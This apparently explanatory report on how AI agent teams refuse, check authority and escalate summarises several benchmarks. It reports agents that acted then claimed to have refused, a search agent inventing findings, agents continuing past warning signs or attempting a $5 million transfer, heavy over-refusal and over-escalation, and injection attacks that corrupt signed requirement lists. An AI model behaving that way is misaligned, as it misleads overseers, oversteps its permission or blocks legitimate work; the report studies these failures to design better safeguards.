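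| Defence | Attacks that caused no explosion | Harmless unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the teams safer but much less cooperative. With the active instruction, one version of GPT-4o accepted 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7% without a defence. GPT-3.5, however, became less safe: the share of attacks that caused no explosion fell from 86.1% to 66.7%. The invented memories caused no loss of cooperation on average, so the trade-off that the paper's title calls a tax applied only to the instructions. Apparently, the agents learned from one worked example what a malicious request looks like, whereas a general warning made them suspicious of anything unusual.

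Whether a general warning is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an agent team meets one attack for every 99 harmless unusual requests, and the averages in the table apply. The passive instruction then prevents about 0.1 successful attacks and causes about 34 additional refusals. It is justified only if a successful attack is at least 330 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. An attack that causes an explosion is easily that bad, but one that results in a badly named branch probably isn't. A team could therefore reserve the strictest checks for deletions, payments and permissions.

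The differences in safety between the four defences are small compared with the variation between runs, so we can't tell from the table which is best. The drop in cooperation is much larger, but it was measured on only six unusual requests. All the models are old. Peigné and colleagues tested simple attacks, and a more skilful attacker might get past the invented memory as well.

### Recognising when not to act

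A good recipient has to tell proper requests from improper ones, and only a test with both kinds can measure this. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks for agents with tools. The two tasks in a pair differ in a single detail, which determines whether the agent should act or should instead refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right, and one that decides at random gets at most a quarter right on average.

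Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. Models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act, but only 59.1% of those in which they should not. The next table groups the pairs by the reason for not acting.

| Reason not to act | Average share of pairs with both tasks right |
|---|---|
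| The agent lacks a tool, or a tool fails | 61% |
| The action is too risky for its purpose | 46% |
| Information is missing, ambiguous or conflicting | 40% |
| The instructions contradict one another | 33% |

Agents noticed requests they couldn't carry out more easily than requests that made no sense. When tested on contradictory instructions, they completed 90% of the proper tasks but held back on only 41% of the contradictory ones. In 74% of the failures where the problem came to light during the work, the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool result and continued anyway.

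An agent should also check all its instructions before it acts on any of them. For example, a reviewer that has to merge one branch and delete another should check both instructions first. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Agents declined or asked about as often in tasks that could change data (63%) as in tasks that only called for a report (62%). Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

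When agents should have held back, they did so correctly in 59.9% of runs and went ahead in 19.7%. In 17.8% they stopped but didn't clearly say that they were declining, which would leave a peer waiting for work that nobody is doing. In the remaining 2.6% they took the action and then claimed to have refused, which is especially dangerous because the requester has no reason to look for damage.

Liu and colleagues tested agents with requests from users, so agents may do better or worse with requests from peers. Stronger models have come out since, but a newer model isn't necessarily better at holding back. Successive Claude and Gemini models improved at it, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks and worse at declining them. A team that replaces its reviewer's model should therefore retest the reviewer with paired requests, for example an ordinary merge and the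 same merge with a failed test in the log.

### Checking who asked and on whose behalf

Several grounds for refusal depend on whether an approval is real. Suppose a coder writes, "The user said we can skip the payment tests." The reviewer first has to confirm that this coder sent the message. It should rely on the sender's name that the delivery software attaches, because anyone can type a name into a message. Next, it needs to find the user's approval in a place where only the user can write, such as a protected task list. Finally, it has to check that the approval covers this action. Permission to skip the tests for Monday's version doesn't extend to code the coder added on Tuesday.

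Between companies, agents can't rely on shared software, so they use digital signatures. The sender's software calculates a signature from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. If each agent in a chain signs what it hands on, the recipient can trace a request back to the person who started it. This protection is often incomplete. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets agents sign the card that describes them, but *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it defines no such protection for the messages they exchange.

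Their experiment tested whether a signed request still matches what the user wanted. A lead agent read the user's request and listed each requirement as an exact quotation with a rule that software could check. The software signed the list and passed it to two workers and a final agent, which combined the workers' proposals into a decision. Before carrying out the decision, the software compared it with the list.

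With the small model Qwen3-8B, signing the lists reduced the share of runs under attack that ended in a decision against the user's requirements from 69.4% to 9.0%. No run with a signed list ended in such a decision when the attacker altered the list in transit. Software that checked decisions caught 78.7% of the violations, compared with 59.0% for a language model. But some models made fewer correct decisions with signed lists. With gpt-oss-20b, the share of runs that ended in a correct decision was 28.7 points lower than with an ordinary structured list.

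The signature offered no protection against attacks that came before the lead agent wrote the list. When the researchers added one malicious line to what the lead read beforehand, it often recorded a distorted requirement, and the software gave that requirement a genuine signature. They then designed a stricter check of the list before signing, which blocked all of these attacks but also refused many proper requests.

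| Model | Violations with signed lists, no malicious line | Violations with the malicious line | Proper requests the stricter check refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

The stricter check had an easy task, because the attacks followed fixed templates and the researchers had taken its word lists from them. A new wording might get through. All three models are also small, and a stronger lead might be fooled less often. The argument still holds for larger models, however, because a signature shows only who signed a text and that nobody has altered it since, not whether the text was right in the first place. Chen and colleagues cite a similar weakness in online shopping, where text in a product description led agents to fill a basket with items the user didn't want and approve it with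 a valid signature.

A recipient can reduce this risk by comparing the request with the user's original words. If the user wrote "skip the slow payment tests on the test server" and the coder's signed message says "skip the payment tests", the reviewer will notice the difference only if it reads both. Reading both takes extra tokens, so it makes little sense for a routine review, but it is worth doing before a deletion, a payment or a release that nobody can take back.

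## What a refusal should say and how the requester reacts

When a reviewer agent refuses a coder agent's request, the coder uses the reply to decide whether to wait, change the request, ask another agent or give up. If the reply leaves out the reason or the next step, the coder may lose more time than the refusal saved, even if the refusal was justified.

### How agent protocols express a refusal

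KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), a message language for agents from the early 1990s, had two replies for requests an agent couldn't answer. "Error" meant the recipient considered the message malformed. "Sorry" meant it understood the message but had no more informative answer. The requester couldn't tell from "sorry" alone whether the recipient was busy, lacked the information or wasn't allowed to share it. *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* (Labrou and Finin, 1997) defines all of KQML's standard messages.

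In an even older design, agents could decline a task by staying silent. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how a manager announces a task with a deadline, interested agents bid, and the manager awards the contract to one of them. Silence works here because the manager has asked many agents, needs only one, and knows when to stop waiting. But if no bids arrive, the manager can't tell whether every agent is busy or none is able to do the work. The protocol therefore lets it ask for an immediate response, in which agents report that they are busy, ineligible or more interested in other tasks.

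The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, made the reason part of the refusal itself. FIPA (2002) defines a "refuse" message from agent i to agent j about an action a, with a reason φ, as two messages in a row:

1. disconfirm(j, Feasible(a))
2. inform(j, φ ∧ ¬Done(a) ∧ ¬Iᵢ Done(a))

In the first, i tells j that a is not feasible, although j thought it was or might be. In the second, i tells j that φ is true, that nobody has done a, and that i doesn't intend to do it. Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and Iᵢ stands for i's intention. In the standard's example, an agent refuses to reserve a flight from London to Munich because the requester's account has insufficient funds.

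The reason can be empty, since φ may be a statement that is always true. FIPA expects a cooperative agent to explain itself constructively but doesn't guarantee that the requester will understand the explanation. The definition also requires the refusing agent to believe that the action isn't feasible. That fits a refusal to book a flight for lack of funds, but it fits less well when a reviewer refuses to approve a change it hasn't read. The reviewer could easily approve the change, so it would have to count permission as a condition of feasibility. The standard treats a deferral as an "agree" message with a condition attached, such as a low priority or a later start, rather than as a refusal.

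The main current standard is Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A). Version 1.0 dates from March 2026. A2A records each piece of work as a task that is always in one of several states. The table is based on the definitions in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*.

| State | Meaning | What the requester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input required | The agent needs more information | Answer within the same task |
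| Authentication required | The agent needs a credential or an approval | Provide it, and the task can continue |
| Rejected | The agent has decided not to perform the task | Start a new task |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | Start a new task |

An agent can reject a task at the outset or later, once it finds that it "can't or won't proceed". Rejection is final. According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a requester that sends another message to a rejected task gets an error. To ask again, it must open a new task, which can belong to the same conversation, according to *Life of a Task*, a guide from the protocol's documentation. The guide also suggests that agents can negotiate the scope of the work in ordinary messages before creating a task.

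A2A doesn't require an agent to give a reason for a rejection. The agent can attach a message to the new state, but the status record has no separate field for the kind of reason or a retry time. Temporary overload can instead be reported as a system error. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists an exceeded rate limit among these errors, which should distinguish temporary from permanent failures and may include when to try again.

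Companies that implement the protocol sometimes blur these distinctions. Corti, a healthcare AI company, reports rejected tasks as failed on one of its two interfaces, so only the status message distinguishes the two. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives two conflicts the same error code, but only the one labelled "retryable" should be retried. A requester that reads the state or code but skips the text could therefore retry a request that was firmly refused, or abandon one that only had to wait.

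### The parts of a useful refusal

A refusal should first make clear that the answer is no and that the recipient hasn't done the work. Paired tests by Liu and colleagues showed that agents don't always make this clear. A reply such as "I have some concerns about this change" is ambiguous because it could mean that the reviewer is still working on it.

The reply should then name the kind of reason, because that determines what the coder should do next.

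| Kind of reason | Example | Ask the same agent again? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | The review queue is full | Yes, after a stated time | Wait, or ask another reviewer |
| Not authorised | The coder wants someone else's branch deleted | Only with the owner's approval | Ask the owner |
| Not able | The reviewer can't reach the test servers | No | Ask the test agent |
| Not right | The coder wants approval without a review | No | Request an ordinary review |

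A recipient can often do part of what the requester wants, or name an agent that can. It should offer only what it is ready to do and name only agents that are likely to accept. If an overloaded reviewer sends every coder to the same security agent, the requests will queue there instead.

Suppose it is 15:05 and a coder asks for a review while the queue is full. The reviewer's software could reply:

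> "No, I can't take change 212 now because my review queue is full. I haven't read the change. Please resend it once, after 15:40. If you only need the login file checked, the security agent can do that."

Another coder asks the reviewer to approve a change without reading it. This time, the reply could be:

> "No, I won't approve change 215 without a review, and I haven't approved it. Only the user can waive a review. Resending this request won't change my answer. I can review the change if you send it to the normal queue."

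Only the first reply should invite a retry, because a full queue empties with time and the rule about reviews stays the same. An invitation to retry an improper request also gives the coder more chances to get a wrong answer. Suppose the reviewer mistakenly agrees to such a request 2% of the time, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is 18% after ten attempts and 33% after twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, and a coder that learns from each refusal may do better. The reviewer's software should therefore store the decision and return it automatically if the coder repeats the request. If the coder reports that the user has since waived the review, the reviewer should check this and decide again.

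### Silence and acknowledgements

Ignoring a request takes no effort at first, but it can waste more time than refusing in one or two sentences. Suppose a reviewer agent ignores a coder agent's request, and the coder resends it every ten minutes for an hour before giving up. If the reviewer's model needs 30 seconds to read each of the six copies, the reviewer spends three minutes on them and the coder loses an hour.

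Under A2A, an agent that never decides on a request can keep the requester waiting until the connection times out, because by default the requester's call returns only when the task has ended or the agent needs something. Retrying too soon can also fail. Salesforce's *Agent Service Reasoner Errors* lists a retry that arrives while the agent is still working on the original request as one cause of rejection.

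Acknowledging every request, however, creates extra messages. At 9 requests an hour, the coders have 9 acknowledgements an hour to read, and they may reply with thanks, as the meeting-scheduling agents did.

FIPA's *Request Interaction Protocol* (2002) offers a sensible compromise. A recipient that refuses always sends a refusal, but one that agrees sends a separate "agree" message only when notification is necessary. A reviewer that can finish within the time the coder expects could send just the result. If it needs longer, a short message saying when it expects to finish is worth sending. In either case, software can confirm delivery without calling the model.

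Silence is still reasonable when a request goes to many agents and has a deadline, as in the Contract Net, or when no particular agent has to answer a forum post. It can also be the right response to a sender that floods the inbox after a clear refusal. The reviewer's software could then block that sender and tell the user, so an honest coder with a faulty retry loop isn't blocked permanently.

### How much of the reason to give

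A full reason helps an honest requester correct its request, but it can also reveal information. Suppose the user keeps a branch with an unpublished security fix, and a coder without access asks the reviewer to see it. Replying "you may not see this branch" would confirm that the branch exists. Someone could try hundreds of likely names and compile a list of secret branches from the replies. Ghumare warns A2A developers about this risk. Under the A2A specification, agents shouldn't distinguish between a resource that doesn't exist and one the requester isn't allowed to access.

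That rule leaves an honest coder unsure whether it misspelled the name or lacks permission. The reviewer can reduce this confusion with a reply that is true in both cases: "I can't find a branch by that name that you have access to. Please check the name, or ask the user for access." When the requester already knows that the resource exists, the specification recommends a more helpful reply that says which permission is missing.

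A manipulative requester can also use the reason for a refusal to improve its next attempt. If the reviewer explains that it refused a script because the text contained "delete all customers", the requester can send the same script with different wording. If the reviewer explains that it needs the user's approval in the protected task list, the requester gains much less, since it can't write to that list. A recipient can therefore safely disclose a condition it checks independently, but it should be more careful about disclosing the details of any check that depends on the requester's wording.

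Keeping the reason for a refusal secret is usually a poor defence in a team of agents that serves one user. Most coding agents refused in such a team have probably made a mistake, and a vague refusal makes them guess what it was. The reviewing agent could give every requester the general reason and a next step, and put any sensitive details in a record that only the user can read. It shouldn't invent a harmless excuse such as "too busy".

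### Asking and declining among people

In *If You Need Help, Just Ask*, Flynn and Lake (2008) had participants predict how many people would agree to a direct request, then make the request. The participants underestimated the likelihood of a yes by as much as 50%. One reason was that they thought mainly about how much effort the help would take, while the people they asked also felt how awkward it would be to say no.

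The same awkwardness can lead people to accept requests they should refuse. In *Underestimating Our Influence Over Others' Unethical Behavior and Decisions*, Bohns, Roghanizad and Xu (2014) had students ask other students to tell a white lie or commit a small act of vandalism, and again more people agreed than the askers had predicted.

These were requests between people, and an agent doesn't have to face an embarrassed colleague. But language models learn from text people wrote, and developers often train them to be agreeable, so they may imitate polite ways of avoiding a no. "I'll try to get to it" lets a person decline without an argument, but a coder could take it as a promise. A recipient may also say yes even when it has no time or thinks the request improper. The operator should let a recipient agent write a plain no, and should not score it on how pleased requesters are with its replies.

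### When a search tool refuses

Even a clear refusal helps only if the requester acts on it. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested how agents react when a search tool refuses to give results. Search tools normally return the closest passages they find, even when none contains the answer, so the agent may base its answer on irrelevant text.

The researchers used 557 factual questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Agents answered each question twice, once with the full index and once with the passages containing the answer removed. In the second case, they were supposed to abstain, for example by answering "unknown". Their instructions explained how to abstain but didn't mention that the search tool could refuse. In the main comparison, the tool refused every search for an unanswerable question and no others.

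Three of the seven agents, running Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, usually respected a refusal that came with a short explanation. On unanswerable questions, their average abstention rate rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. A sentence in the system prompt telling the agents to answer "unknown" unless the search results supported an answer raised abstention only to 32.3%.

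The wording of the refusal mattered. The table shows the average abstention rate for these three agents and for Haiku alone.

| What the tool returned | Three agents | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal search results | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| Results with a warning that they may be irrelevant | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| An empty list | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 79.5% | 49.7% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% | 57.3% |
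| The explanation and a next step | 92.5% | 80.7% |

The suggested next step, to try a different query or answer "unknown", also prevented wasted searches in one case. On the harder questions, Qwen3-8B searched 1.4 times per question with normal results, 4.1 times when it got only an explanation, and 1.7 times when it got both an explanation and the next step. The warning did little, probably because the agents still had passages to copy from. A reviewer that writes "I have doubts about this, but here are my comments" could similarly struggle to get a coder to stop.

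Other agents kept answering after a refusal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on only 1.4% of unanswerable questions with normal results and 3.2% after a refusal with an explanation. They answered from memory, and were right on 39% of the questions and wrong or hedging on 43%. Search-R1, a model trained to search and rewarded only for correct answers, abstained less than 1% of the time. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning described a finding that the tool had never returned.

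For the two larger Claude models, the sentence in the system prompt raised abstention more than the refusal did, to 17.3%. These models may give more weight to their instructions than to text from a tool, as rules like OpenAI's require, though the experiment didn't test this. The extra abstention wasn't clearly an improvement. On the easier set of questions, Opus 5.5 abstained 21 percentage points more often with the added sentence, but its correct answers from memory fell by 19 points and its wrong answers by only 2. Answering from memory can be useful when the user just wants the answer, and the basic instructions didn't forbid it.

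The refuser in this experiment was a retrieval tool, not a peer agent. It had no workload or authority and didn't judge whether the request was proper, and the agents couldn't argue with it or ask another tool, so the results can't show how often a coder would accept a reviewer's refusal. They do show that a refusal can stop one model but may have almost no effect on another, even when both come from the same company. An operator should test how its own requesters respond to refusals and put the rule for handling refusals in the agents' instructions, because the larger Claude models were more likely to follow it there.

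Some refusals also need enforcement. An agent that can't get a fact from a search tool may already know it, but a coder can't supply the reviewer's approval from memory. If the coder behaved like Search-R1, it might report an approval the reviewer never gave. The software that merges changes should therefore look for the reviewer's own record of approval and ignore the coder's account.

A mistaken refusal does more harm when the requester accepts refusals readily. Chandradevan and colleagues also tested realistic detectors, which had to infer whether a search had failed. The strictest used a language model to remove passages that didn't support an answer. With Haiku on the harder questions, this detector wrongly refused at least one search for 52% of the answerable questions, and the share of correct answers fell from 54% to 45%. A reviewer that mistakes an ordinary request for an improper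 one could likewise stop useful work, especially if it tells an obedient coder not to ask again. The refusal should state the fact it was based on whenever that is safe to disclose, so the coder can point out an error without repeating the whole request.

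## When to escalate to a supervisor or a human

Sometimes an agent can't tell whether to grant or refuse a request. Escalating takes the supervisor's time and makes the requester wait, so it is worthwhile only if the supervisor is sufficiently more likely to decide correctly.

### The escalation rule

Suppose a coder asks the reviewer to merge a change to a settings file that the database also reads, and the reviewer isn't sure whether the user's freeze on the database design covers it. Let p be the chance that the reviewer decides wrongly alone, q the chance that the decision is still wrong after the user has reviewed it, L the loss from a wrong decision, and e the cost of the review. Deciding alone has an expected cost of pL, while escalating has an expected cost of e + qL. The reviewer should therefore escalate when

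(p − q) × L > e

If a wrong merge wastes 200 minutes of work, a review takes 10 minutes and the user is wrong 1% of the time, the threshold is p = 0.01 + 10/200 = 0.06. At p = 0.10, deciding alone loses 20 minutes on average and escalating loses 12. At p = 0.03, deciding alone loses only 6. In the next table, q and e stay the same and the loss changes.

| Decision | Loss (L) | Escalate if p exceeds |
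|---|---|---|
| Name of a branch | 5 | Never |
| Layout of a test file | 20 | 51% |
| Merge during the freeze | 200 | 6% |
| Deletion of live customer data | 20,000 | 1.05% |

As the loss grows, the threshold falls towards q but never below it, so even a disastrous loss doesn't justify escalating to a supervisor that makes the same mistakes as often as the agent does.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a simpler version that assumes the human is never wrong. Under that assumption, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − e/L, which is 95% in the merge example.

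The cost of a review is easy to underestimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, calculates it by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly wage. In a team of agents, the estimate should also include the delay to everyone waiting for the answer and the tokens needed to explain the question.

The best supervisor to ask can depend on how much time a mistake would lose. Suppose a lead agent takes 2 minutes to consult and is wrong 3% of the time. For the merge, asking the lead takes 2 + 0.03 × 200 = 8 minutes on average, including time lost to mistakes, compared with 12 for the user. If a mistake would lose more than 400 minutes, the user's greater accuracy outweighs the extra time needed to ask them.

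The rule covers only decisions the reviewer is allowed to make, so the reviewer can't waive a mandatory review just because p is small. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a stricter rule, where an agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. That rule interrupts the user for many harmless irreversible actions, such as sending a routine email, but it also makes an agent with a bad estimate of p stop before a deletion.

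### When the agent misjudges its own accuracy

An agent is well calibrated if about 10% of the decisions to which it assigns a 10% chance of error turn out wrong. Suppose the merge has a 10% chance of error, but the reviewer estimates 3%. It decides alone and loses an expected 20 minutes, instead of the 12 it would lose by escalating. An estimate of 7% would also have been too low, but the reviewer would still have escalated because 7% is above the threshold.

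Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a general limit on this loss. If an agent uses the correct threshold, its regret, meaning the average extra cost compared with an agent that knows the true probabilities, satisfies

regret ≤ L × average error in the estimated probability

A wrong estimate changes the decision only if it falls on the other side of the threshold from the true value. The extra loss, or regret, is then L times the distance from the true value to the threshold, here 200 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 8. That distance can't exceed the error in the estimate, here 0.07, so the bound on regret is 200 × 0.07 = 14. The regret can exceed this bound if an operator sets the threshold in the wrong place.

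An agent whose error estimates are right on average can still fail to escalate risky requests. Suppose an error loses 200 minutes, escalating takes 10 minutes, and an escalated request still has a 1% chance of error. Escalating then saves time only when the chance of error without it is above 6%. Now suppose 90 requests each carry a 1% chance of error and 10 carry a 40% chance. An agent that estimates 5% for every request is almost exactly right on average, but it never escalates. On each risky request it loses an average of 0.39 × 200 − 10 = 68 minutes. The operator should therefore check whether the agent's estimates separate risky requests from safe ones, as well as whether their average is right.

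Shaikh describes self-escalation, in which an agent recognises partway through a task that it will probably fail and hands the work to a stronger model. At every step, the agent updates its estimated chance of success, using software trained on past tasks with known outcomes to interpret signals such as the model's uncertainty about its next word. When it escalates, the agent passes its partial reasoning, tool results and evidence to the stronger model as text.

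In a simulation, the weaker model solved 60% of tasks alone and the stronger one 90%. When some failing attempts produced the same signals as successful ones, the agent could not tell from those signals that it should escalate. As the share of such failures rose from 0 to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent escalated in 37% of cases instead of 47%, although it needed help just as often. Changing the escalation threshold cannot fix this, because the agent compares the threshold with an estimate that is already wrong.

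The same simulation gives a reason to make quick checks before escalating. An agent that considered only whether to escalate immediately or finish alone escalated 68% of tasks and was right 93.4% of the time. One that also considered what it might learn by continuing escalated 40% and was right 96.0% of the time, at a lower cost. Both accuracy figures are higher than the stronger model's 90%, partly because Shaikh assumed that this model does equally well on easy and hard tasks. In a first test with two small coding models, escalating partway through gave better results for the same cost than waiting for a complete answer. A reviewing agent unsure about a merge could spend 30 seconds reading the test log before interrupting the user.

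### How well models judge when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most tests, the prompt included a simple rule's prediction and how often that rule was right.

The models differed greatly in how high the stated accuracy had to be before they acted. GPT-5-mini acted about half the time when it was only 53%. Llama 3.3 70B would have escalated more than half the time even at 100%, according to the researchers' fitted line. Neither model would suit the merge example, where the reviewer should act only if it is at least 94% likely to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66%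 of 304 comparisons.

Telling a model how bad a wrong answer is compared with escalating helped most when the model could also use extended reasoning. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct choices from 62.0% to 63.9%, and adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. The same two changes raised GPT-5-mini's share from 64.7% to 75.8% and then to 87.1%.

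After training on worked calculations, Qwen3.5-9B followed the rule almost perfectly. But the prompts included the probability that its prediction was right, so it learned to apply the rule, not to estimate its own accuracy. When the prompts left out that probability, the model made one up, and about 84% of its choices were correct. An operator can supply better figures by recording, for each kind of request, which of the reviewer's past decisions proved wrong.

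Coding agents have similar trouble noticing when they need help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives them tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that comes to light only during the work. Some agents confidently filled the gap with a false belief. Others noticed their uncertainty but made the mistake anyway, or asked broad questions that missed the problem. The benchmark combines the share of questions that were useful (P) and the share of obstacles they addressed (R) into a single score:

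2PR / (P + R)

An agent that asks ten questions to resolve three of four obstacles has a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.75, so it scores 0.43. Asking about everything doesn't earn a high score. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a version of this score improved its questions and its success rate, including on kinds of tasks it had not trained on.

### DiscernBench: cooperate, refuse or escalate

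*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests whether an agent that receives a request from a supervisor or colleague correctly chooses to cooperate, refuse or escalate. Its 600 scenarios are built from public records, mostly reports of emergencies and of aviation, shipping and other transport accidents. Each of the three responses is correct in a third of the scenarios.

In one scenario, a company asks a pilot to fly passengers at night in a type of aircraft he has not completed the required night training for. The correct answer is to refuse, because the pilot knows about the gap and has the authority to turn the flight down himself. Escalation is correct when the decision belongs to someone else, for example when a request would bypass a required approval.

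Each request appeared in four framings, making 2,400 cases. One framing was neutral, and the other three added urgency, the requester's rank or an appeal to help the team. The facts stayed the same, so the correct answer did not change. Three human annotators judged 600 of the cases, and their majority verdict matched the intended answer in 96% of them.

The researchers compared three arrangements. In the first, a single agent decided directly. In the second, the agent first received a report from one specialist that had considered policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight together. In the third, three specialists each considered one of these. If they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their minds. A final agent then decided. The table shows averages over eight models. Over-escalation is the share of cases that the agent escalated when it should have cooperated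 or refused.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Over-escalation | Same answer in all four framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 59.1% | 3.8% | 83.9% |
| One specialist, then a decision | 59.9% | 15.8% | 82.0% |
| Three specialists, then a decision | 55.5% | 28.3% | 72.6% |

The best single agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right in 73.2% of cases. With three specialists, its accuracy fell to 55.4% and its over-escalation rose from 7.2% to 56.1%. But the two weakest single agents became more accurate when three specialists deliberated. As a single agent, Qwen-2.5-7B never escalated unnecessarily, but only 41% of its decisions to cooperate were correct, so low over-escalation isn't always a good sign.

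If each escalation takes the user ten minutes to review, and the reviewer receives 9 proper requests an hour and escalates 28% of them unnecessarily, the user loses about 25 minutes of every hour. At 3.8%, the user would lose about three and a half minutes. Real rates should be lower because the benchmark's cases are harder than ordinary code reviews, but the difference is large enough that an operator should measure them.

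### How one specialist can sway the decision

When two specialists agreed and the third did not, the final agent often followed the third. The table shows how often it did so when only one specialist had recommended the action.

| Model | Lone call to escalate | Lone call to refuse | Lone call to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 69.8% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 56.6% | 43.4% | 2.4% |
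| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2% | 21.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | 40.6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.4% | 89.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0% | 4.6% | 80.5% |

A final agent should sometimes follow a lone specialist, because that specialist can be right. But when Mistral-Small-24B was the final agent and escalated because only one specialist recommended it, it was wrong about 72% of the time. Its prompt had told it not to escalate merely because the specialists disagreed or the case was serious.

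A final agent that escalates whenever any specialist objects will raise more false alarms than one that follows the majority. Suppose three specialists each wrongly object to 10% of harmless requests, independently of one another. At least one will object to 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of these requests, but two or more will object to only 2.8%, so the first agent will escalate nearly ten times as many harmless requests as the second.

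Sheshanarayana and Magar also replaced the final agent with a majority vote on the specialists' first recommendations. With the vote, over-escalation averaged 14.7% and accuracy 59.7% across the eight models, excluding cases without a majority. Qwen-2.5-7B had almost 500 such cases. In a separate test of three models, removing the oversight specialist reduced over-escalation for all three. For Phi-4, it fell from 41.9% to 22.7%.

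The design accounts for part of the result. Each specialist looked for a different reason not to cooperate, and none had the job of estimating the harm from delay. A team with a specialist that argued for getting the work done might escalate less. The eight models are also old, six of them have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and each ran only once in each arrangement. The agents also could not ask a clarifying question or grant part of a request.

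A coding team can still use the finding cautiously. It should probably have one reviewer consider policy, harm and oversight together before adding three more agents. If the team does use specialists, it should give more weight to a lone objector who cites a rule or fact the others missed, such as the user's freeze, than to one who expresses general concern.

### The supervisor's limited attention

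The escalation rule treats q and e as fixed, but both rise when agents escalate too much, because the user's queue gets longer and a tired user checks less carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found, in a simulation with an assumed pattern of fatigue, that escalating every action let more dangerous actions through than escalating about two thirds of them. If overload raises the user's error rate from 1% to 5%, the threshold in the merge example rises from 6% to 10%.

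An operator can protect the user with an interruption budget, a limit on how many questions an agent may ask. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks, with budgets of one to three questions per task. Simulated customers revealed their preferences only when asked. The table gives task scores out of 100 for all eight models, and the average number of questions for three GPT models.

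| Questions allowed | Questions asked, three models | Score, three models | Score, eight models | Gain from asking kept, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.12 | 58.9 | 49.4 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.14 | 56.2 | 46.6 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.63 | 54.5 | 45.4 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 50.9 | 42.3 | 49% |

Without a limit, the eight models asked an average of 2.84 questions. The paper emphasises that budgets kept 86 to 94% of the score, but agents that could ask nothing already earned about 35.5 points, or 72% of it. The last column is therefore a better measure of how much of the score a budget loses. The first permitted question added about 6.8 points, the second 3.1 and the third 1.2. Budgets of one, two and three questions reduced the burden on the user by 73%, 52% and 36%, measured by the number of questions plus a penalty for those that were hard to read or unnecessary.

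A firm limit on questions worked much better than telling agents to ask sparingly, which reduced the burden by only 16%. The right limit depends on the model. On the telecom tasks, without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. An operator that gave both the same limit would either let GPT-4.1 waste the user's time or block useful questions from GPT-6-Astra.

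Agents also asked better questions when they checked each one against a record of the user's earlier answers. The check reduced the burden on users by a further 13% and lowered the score by less than one point. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Agents that reviewed their questions without the record did worse than agents that placed the same burden on the user but skipped the review. In the coding team, all seven agents could share a list of the user's decisions, so the user would only have to explain the database freeze once.

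Limits on questions need an exception for dangerous actions. In the experiment, an agent that had used up its budget had to continue with reasonable defaults, but mandatory confirmations didn't count towards the limit. Guessing a shopper's favourite colour does little harm, but guessing whether the user wants to delete a customer table could do a lot. A reviewer with no questions left should refuse or postpone a dangerous action. If several decisions are waiting and the user has time for only one, the reviewer should send the one with the largest expected saving, (p − q) × L, per minute of the user's time.

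### When nobody answers

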